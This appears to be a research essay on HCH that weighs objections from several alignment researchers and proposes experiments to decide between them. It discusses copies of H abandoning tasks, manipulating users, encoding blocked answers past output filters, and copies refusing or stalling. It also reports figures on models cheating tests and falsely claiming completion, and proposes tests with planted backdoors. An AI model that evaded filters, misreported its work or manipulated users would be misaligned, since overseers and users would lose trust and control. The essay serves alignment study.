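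Perhaps a first-generation assistant would finish its work before any of this mattered. If H is checking a step in a proof, he has no reason to do anything else. The commenter called this hope "undesirably hand-wavy", because the stakes could rise very suddenly. Suppose the users ask for the last piece of information they need to build an AI as capable as people in every field. H may have had no reason to depart from the task until then, but he would now have an enormous one, just as HCH became able to do what they built it for. A slow transition wouldn't help much. If H can foresee where his answer will lead, the answer matters just as much to him if the results take two years instead of two minutes.

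One argument for Udell's side is that if H is an alignment researcher and the users ask him how to align an AI, he is unlikely to change the subject, since this is what he most wants to work on. He is more likely to depart from their wishes in the details, such as whose instructions the new AI will follow and when it may refuse them. The users would find those details hard to check, since they are asking HCH because they can't design the system themselves.

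### Instructions, training and checks

Instructing H to answer the question and do nothing else works only as long as H chooses to obey, and in the "42" example he wouldn't. H could promise in advance to obey, but Collman points out that people can't make truly binding promises. Collman adds that people should clearly overrule any fixed set of rules in some cases, so an H who never did so would sometimes do harm.

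Developers might look for someone who obeys rules whatever the consequences. Collman called this person "Kant 2.0", after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, and thought a good enough argument might persuade him to care about consequences. Kant 2.0 might also hand over dangerous information because the rules told him to answer. A second person who did care about consequences could check his answers for such dangers. But Collman doubted that anyone would stick to the rules in every circumstance, and was pretty sure that we wouldn't want a system based on the values of someone who did.

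Always answering the question he was asked is a high standard for H. Surgeons and judges keep to their duties despite real temptation, and H only has to do so on questions that actually come up. But a surgeon can usually assume that other people will deal with whatever is outside her job. The top copy of H in HCH may have just learned something that nobody else in the world knows, which makes it much harder for him to leave the matter to someone else.

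Limiting what H can see might help. Collman expects fewer problems in forms of debate where the judge sees only one step of the argument. If the rules tell the judge to do X, and a conclusion on the page is "Don't do X" with no reason given, the judge will probably do X. Copies of H in the middle of a tree are often in a similar position, since they see short replies and not all the work behind them, but unlike Collman's judge, they can ask for the reasons.

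Another option is to reject any output that doesn't answer the question. The commenter thought this would make H concentrate on the task more often, but only by making the alternatives less effective, without changing what he wants. If H believes he must communicate the number 42 and a filter blocks it, he will look for a permitted answer that conveys the number. If asked to name some French towns, for example, he could name 42 of them. The commenter compared filtering to "boxing", or confining an AI whose aims its developers don't trust, and worried that it would become more dangerous as the system became more capable.

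A tighter limit would allow only yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Collman thinks this largely removes the problem in practice, though the judge in a debate could still choose a wrong answer for the sake of its effects. But people would have to break every open question into many small ones. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one item out of a million, but only if someone has already written the list. Some questions also rest on a misunderstanding, and the only safe reply may be to point it out, which a yes-or-no answer can't do.

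### What being a node does to H

A node's situation is far from the ordinary working day that these remedies all assume for H. Udell describes HCH as a university building with a library, a pantry and a computer with no internet connection. A researcher goes in with a question, and the door locks behind him for several hours. The copies he consults work in copies of the same rooms. At the end the original researcher walks out, but Udell doesn't say what happens to the copies.

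A researcher who knows how the building works may wonder which copy he is. In cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion people, if he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, his chance of being the one who leaves the building is less than one in a billion. He may have only a few hours left, with no prospect of seeing his family or getting any credit for his answer. Many people would keep working, but others might refuse, or use their replies to ask for more time. Because the researchers are copies of the same person, if one refuses, many others are likely to refuse too.

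Wentworth expected his own copies to refuse politely. He thought they might be willing to test HCH, but that their output would probably be something like "lol nope" because they wouldn't believe HCH works. He didn't mention any resentment at being copies. Developers could therefore avoid this particular refusal by choosing an H who believes in the method, though they would lose the help of some of its sharpest critics. A copy who lost interest and returned a plausible guess would do more damage than one who openly refused, because an open refusal is easy to notice.

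Christiano's definition makes the problem less severe, because the Hugh whom the machine imitates can be an ordinary employee who goes home in the evening. A perfect imitation of his answers would include his ordinary attitude to work. But Hugh may know what the developers plan to do with his answers, and may try to answer as he would want every copy to answer. This should make him more reliable inside the tree. If every copy replaced the question he received with one he thought more important, the tree couldn't even multiply 351 by 5,019, and a Hugh who cares about results would see that. The copies also know that the person asking them is another Hugh, who has the same values and probably a good reason to ask.

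### When H and the user want different things

Only the top copy may be answering someone other than H. If the user is also H, the "42" example is hardly an objection, because he would be glad that his question had gone unanswered. But developers would probably collect answers from a few carefully chosen people and offer the system to many others. The commenter pointed out that anyone they choose will have somewhat different values from the rest of us, so we won't agree with all the values HCH takes from H.

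Suppose H believes it's wrong to kill animals for food, and a chicken farmer asks HCH how to cut his costs. H might answer the question or openly refuse. He might also give sound advice for several years while gradually leading the farmer to sell the farm. An ordinary person would find it difficult to carry out this plan, but HCH could work out exactly what to say in each reply. All three responses could be aligned with H. H might even say the third is aligned with the farmer, because he is sure the farmer would agree with him after enough thought, but the farmer would have no say in that prediction.

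Making H a team would bring in more points of view, and the members might restrain one another, but a team wouldn't help a farmer whose values none of its members shared. Developers could instead choose someone who is strongly committed to serving whoever he is helping, as a good lawyer serves clients she dislikes. HCH would inherit that commitment if it were one of H's values, but might not if it were only a goal he had adopted for the sake of his salary and career, because a copy that exists for only a few hours can't benefit from either.

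## Which tests could decide between the views

Supporters and critics of HCH have argued mostly from what they imagine copies of a person would do. An experiment can decide between their views only if the two sides predict different results and write down their predictions first. Ought's relay experiment couldn't decide between Shah's view and Wentworth's because both expected the players to struggle.

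### Problems with hidden answers

In 2018, Christiano suggested looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He ruled out inventing Hessian-free optimization because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Today the example has a different problem, because any capable language model was probably trained on text describing the method.

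Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a way around this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They study research tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and their experiments need substitute tasks with known answers. They propose using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff, so that only the experimenters have the answers. They also propose tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, as in Cotra's sandwiching.

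Researchers could test HCH by giving these problems to trees of identical copies, varying the depth, the number of subquestions and the time per node separately. With ten subquestions per copy, a tree of six levels has 111,111 nodes, which is too many for volunteers but manageable with a model. Since H can be a procedure, this tree would be a real HCH with a depth limit and the model as H, so approximation error wouldn't affect the result. In half the runs, the scientists who solved the problem could supply a good way to divide it.

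| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores keep rising as the tree grows, even with little time per node | Christiano's, that people with little time can work out deep theories together |
| Scores level off, and only more time per node raises them | Yudkowsky's, that a tree can't make good use of ideas its members have no time to learn |
| Scores rise only when the scientists supply the division | Wentworth's, that good divisions are hard to find |
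| Scores fall as the tree grows | Wentworth's, that bureaucracies get worse with size |

These patterns are hard to see in small samples. Researchers would need nearly 400 problems for each tree to have an 80% chance of telling a tree that solves 40% of its problems from one that solves 50%. By comparison, Ought's film-review experiment had 49 arguments.

Some of the problems should have no solution, to test the hope that a cautious H would admit when the tree can't solve a problem. Models might do badly on these. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A tree built from such models could fail because of the models' habits rather than because of the tree, so researchers should also run smaller trees of people.

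Six levels are very few compared with an ideal HCH, and either side could blame the size of the tree for a disappointing result. In one discussion, a participant remarked that another's view seemed compatible with iterated amplification working even if nobody could ever demonstrate it. A small experiment can still provide evidence about a huge tree if researchers read the records of failed runs and find out why they failed. If the tree ran out of copies before it had checked every case, a larger tree might succeed. But if H never thought of the necessary question, or received the right answer and rejected it, more identical copies in the same situation wouldn't help.

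### Whether companies have already run the test

Wentworth thinks researchers hardly need such experiments. He argues that the existing world provides far more evidence than any experiment, with far less effort, and that researchers who ignore it will make progress orders of magnitude more slowly. If people can keep naming real problems that nobody divides well, he considers plans that rely on dividing problems to be already unworkable. The participant he was answering thought both sides could trade examples forever, and wanted to discuss how the field could record predictions in advance and revise its views based on the results.

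Wentworth called Ought's decision to run the relay a great thing to do. In 2019, before he knew the results, he asked Christiano what the fallback would be when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano said more foundational research. By 2022 Christiano had largely moved on to that research, which Wentworth took as a sign that experiments can correct a bad idea. But Wentworth complained that new researchers were taking up the idea faster than anyone could finish new experiments.

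Companies provide a lot of evidence, but the possible causes of failure are hard to separate. When a large project fails, conflicting interests, poor communication and a bad division of the work may all have contributed, and HCH removes only some of these. More examples of failed projects wouldn't settle how much each cause matters, because no company gives the same project to ten engineers for ten weeks and to a hundred engineers for one week each, with the same skills and incentives.

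Wentworth's experience could still help researchers choose the tasks. He could list problems that companies with honest, cooperative staff have repeatedly failed to divide, and forecast how a tree of copies would do on them. If the tree did well, that would count against his inference from companies to HCH. If it failed for the reasons he gave, HCH's supporters could no longer argue that removing office politics is what would let HCH succeed where companies fail.

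### What 100 million harmless questions would prove

Christiano would test a very large number of simple questions to find out whether any can turn H against the task. He imagined H as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed on every danger the developers can think of. He estimated that one person producing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspected that people making some effort to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, a year's work by ten people would be worth between 20 million and two billion random queries.

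Christiano therefore thought it would be easy to test 100 million queries, the number he felt pretty safe relying on. He would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful H, and if it did, he thought developers could probably strengthen H against it. He was far less comfortable with 10³⁰ queries, and wasn't sure where between those two numbers attacks would start to appear.

If a fraction p of all queries are attacks, the chance that n random queries include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is 10⁸, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. So if the search finds no attacks, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three queries in 100 million are attacks. The table applies this bound to cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion nodes and to Shah's figure of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) nodes. It assumes that each node reads one message and that these messages resemble the ones the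 developers tested.

| Random queries with no attack | Highest attack rate not ruled out | Attacks this allows among 1.1 billion nodes | Attacks this allows among 2¹⁰⁰ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,700 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 | 4 × 10²² |
| 10 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | Practically none | 4 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of attacks could be zero. If Christiano's more optimistic guess about deliberate searching is right, ten people could reach a reassuring limit for the smaller tree in a few years. No search could get near such a limit for the larger tree, so security amplification would have to make attacks at least 4 × 10²² times rarer than the search can show, which is about 75 bits in Christiano's measure of complexity.

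Developers can't verify an improvement that large, but they could test whether amplification works at all. They could train a model with a deliberate weakness, so that about one query in 1,000 makes it stop cooperating, and then compare the model alone with a group of copies that splits up each query. If the failure rate fell a thousandfold in each round of amplification, eight rounds would be enough to reach the full improvement, provided the trend continued. Christiano should expect the rate to fall in every round, but critics should expect little or no fall when the weakness is to a tempting argument, because the copies who judge the argument's parts share the weakness. Developers should therefore plant weaknesses to arguments as well as to particular phrases.

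Wentworth worries about messages that get through because copies like passing them on. Random queries will include few of these, so he could also expect a search to find no attacks, and that result wouldn't answer him. Researchers could instead run small trees, collect the replies that reach each level, and measure the proportion that contain false but exciting claims. Wentworth should expect this proportion to rise towards the top, while anyone who trusts the copies to check one another should expect it to fall. This would test messages that a tree produces, though a tree with 100,000 nodes has far fewer messages to select from than one with 10³⁰.

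### Finding aims that nobody put into words

Yudkowsky's objection is about harm that no single copy would notice, so finding no attacks wouldn't answer it either. A proof that HCH is ascription universal would go further. Even if a program was "up to something" that a somewhat larger HCH couldn't detect, an observer who accepted the proof would not take that as evidence that something bad was about to happen.

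The proof would have to make assumptions about H. Shimi's 2021 essay *Epistemology of HCH* points out that people describe H with words like "cooperative" and "reasonable", and that defining those words precisely may be as hard as defining good judgment. The conclusion would also apply only to observers with suitable beliefs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gives the example of Google engineers who conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well. A user who knows or believes different things might disagree.

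A disproof of HCH's universality would remove one of the main reasons to trust HCH, but it wouldn't show that HCH is dangerous, since the knowledge HCH missed might be harmless. The disproof would still matter for real systems, because Christiano doesn't expect the practical versions he considers to be universal unless the corresponding ideal ones are. A proof would help less, because he thinks the practical versions would need further ideas even if the ideal ones were universal.

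Before anyone has a proof, researchers could look for counterexamples among the hard cases that Christiano describes. Each is a program that someone chose because it had answered past questions correctly:

- A program makes deductions from rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If the researchers built a simulated Bob, they know whether the rule is true, and can ask HCH how far to trust it.
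- A program simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob. HCH has to work out what the simulation implies about the two people.
- A program forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers. The rows stand for facts that nobody has labelled, and the program picks the table with the largest determinant that satisfies certain constraints. HCH has to discover what the rows mean and whether to trust the other entries, even if it has no argument for why the method works.

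Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably handle even the last case, but programs like this one, which "just work", worry him much more than programs whose reasoning people can follow. Yudkowsky should expect HCH to fail at least when a program relies on concepts that no copy has time to learn. Success on small programs would be encouraging but wouldn't show how quickly the effort grows with program size.

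Researchers can also plant the hidden aim themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team tells an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with help from AI agents. The researchers then record which errors the second team misses. In a version for HCH, a small tree could design software using a library of components, some of which look harmless individually but create a backdoor when combined. Researchers would give other trees a clean library to measure how often the copies raise false alarms.

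Christiano should expect a well-trained H to find most of the backdoors, and Yudkowsky should expect H to miss the ones that no copy can understand in the time allowed. If the tree misses a backdoor, researchers can check whether any copy received enough information to notice it. If the tree finds them all, that only shows it can find the kinds of backdoor this team knows how to hide.

Christiano's example of two innocent questions needs a separate test because nobody plants anything in it. Volunteers could describe what they want from a savings plan while researchers privately record the volunteers' other wishes, such as being able to withdraw the money at any time. A tree would then draw up the plan from the description alone. If plans from deeper trees violated these wishes more often, that would support the view that good intentions get lost between copies.

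Even when every report in the tree is correct, H might combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe but all share one unproven assumption. If each paper alone doubles the odds that the model is safe, ten independent papers multiply the odds by 1,024, while ten that depend entirely on the same assumption may multiply them by little more than two. Copies of one person will share many assumptions without noticing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on forecasts of correlated events, and researchers could test a tree the same way.

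### Paying people to ignore the question

The dispute over whether HCH would answer the question it receives is partly about how real people behave, so researchers could test it with real money. Suppose a user will win £5 if she gets the right answer to "What is the capital of Mongolia?" The person playing H knows the answer and has agreed to help her. But if he writes "42" instead, the researchers will donate to a charity of his choice, and they vary the amount from £1 to £10,000.

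Collman's argument predicts that more people will write "42" as the donation grows. Udell's plan for a meek assistant requires at least some carefully chosen people to keep answering at every amount. In other rounds, the form could have room for both answers, or could reject "42" so researchers can see whether people include the number in a permitted answer anyway.

If many carefully chosen people abandoned the question for a £100 donation, it would be hard to expect HCH to stay on task when lives are at stake. Finding that nobody abandoned it for £10,000 would be weaker evidence that HCH would stay on task, because H might one day believe that his answer could save millions of people. The people in the experiment would also lack H's billion assistants, who might discover such a reason and help him act on it. The experiment would measure only task-alignment, since someone who prefers the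 donation to the user's £5 may be acting exactly in line with his values.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these tests work only if someone already knows the right answer, where an error was planted, or what a user privately wants. Perhaps nobody knows the right answers to the questions people would most want to ask HCH. If good judgment is defined as whatever HCH concludes, no test can show that HCH is wrong. But Christiano called HCH only a model of enlightened judgment, and a model can be wrong, so critics and supporters need another standard to judge it by.

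Science sometimes provides a test that can show an HCH is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the substance that many nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. An HCH made from one of those physicists might well have concluded that the aether existed, however large the tree was. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. No similar experiment can show that an HCH is wrong about what we owe to future generations.

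For questions like that, Shimi falls back on another alignment researcher's method, which is to check HCH against firm intuitions. The method also involves preferring simple theories and testing them on new cases, to see whether their answers come to seem right after enough reflection. This could expose an HCH that gives absurd answers to easy moral questions. It is less useful against a tree that selects for persuasive answers, because a persuasive falsehood may also come to seem right on reflection. Shimi also notes that Ought uses its experiments to study what HCH can do and assumes that HCH is aligned, so even excellent scores wouldn't show that it is.

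Recent work on supervising AI has the same difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and a method that grades each step of a model's reasoning. Step-by-step grading has had good results in mathematics, where people can check each step, but open-ended work often has no labels showing which steps are correct. The survey concludes that it is too early to rank the three methods for AI agents in everyday use.

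One way to manage with less knowledge is to ask experts which answers they can rule out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this method for tasks that are beyond any single expert. In a simple version, each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that is right 70% of the time will then give the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, which is a third of its 30% error rate. Researchers who observe the 10% can calculate the 70% without knowing the right answer to any question. They could score HCH in the same way, using experts who know things H doesn't. But the estimate will be too high if experts tend to rule out obvious mistakes and HCH makes subtle ones.

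The people who judge the answers can also distort the results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that even well-trained judges may assume a model is competent, reasoning that nobody would otherwise pay them to evaluate it. A judge who knows that a billion copies worked on an answer might trust it for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore not tell judges which answers come from HCH, and should mix in some convincing wrong ones.

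Researchers could also compare two trees, one built from copies of H on a good day and the other from copies of H on a bad day. Or they could give two trees the same question in different words. If the trees reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both trees would share H's blind spots.

Researchers don't need to know the right answers to test the claim that HCH matches a person thinking for a long time. They could use a model as H and compare one long run with a tree of short ones, on both moral and factual questions. Two long runs will sometimes disagree, and how often they do provides a baseline. If the tree disagrees with the long runs no more often than they disagree with each other, the claim holds for that model and those questions, even if all the answers are wrong.
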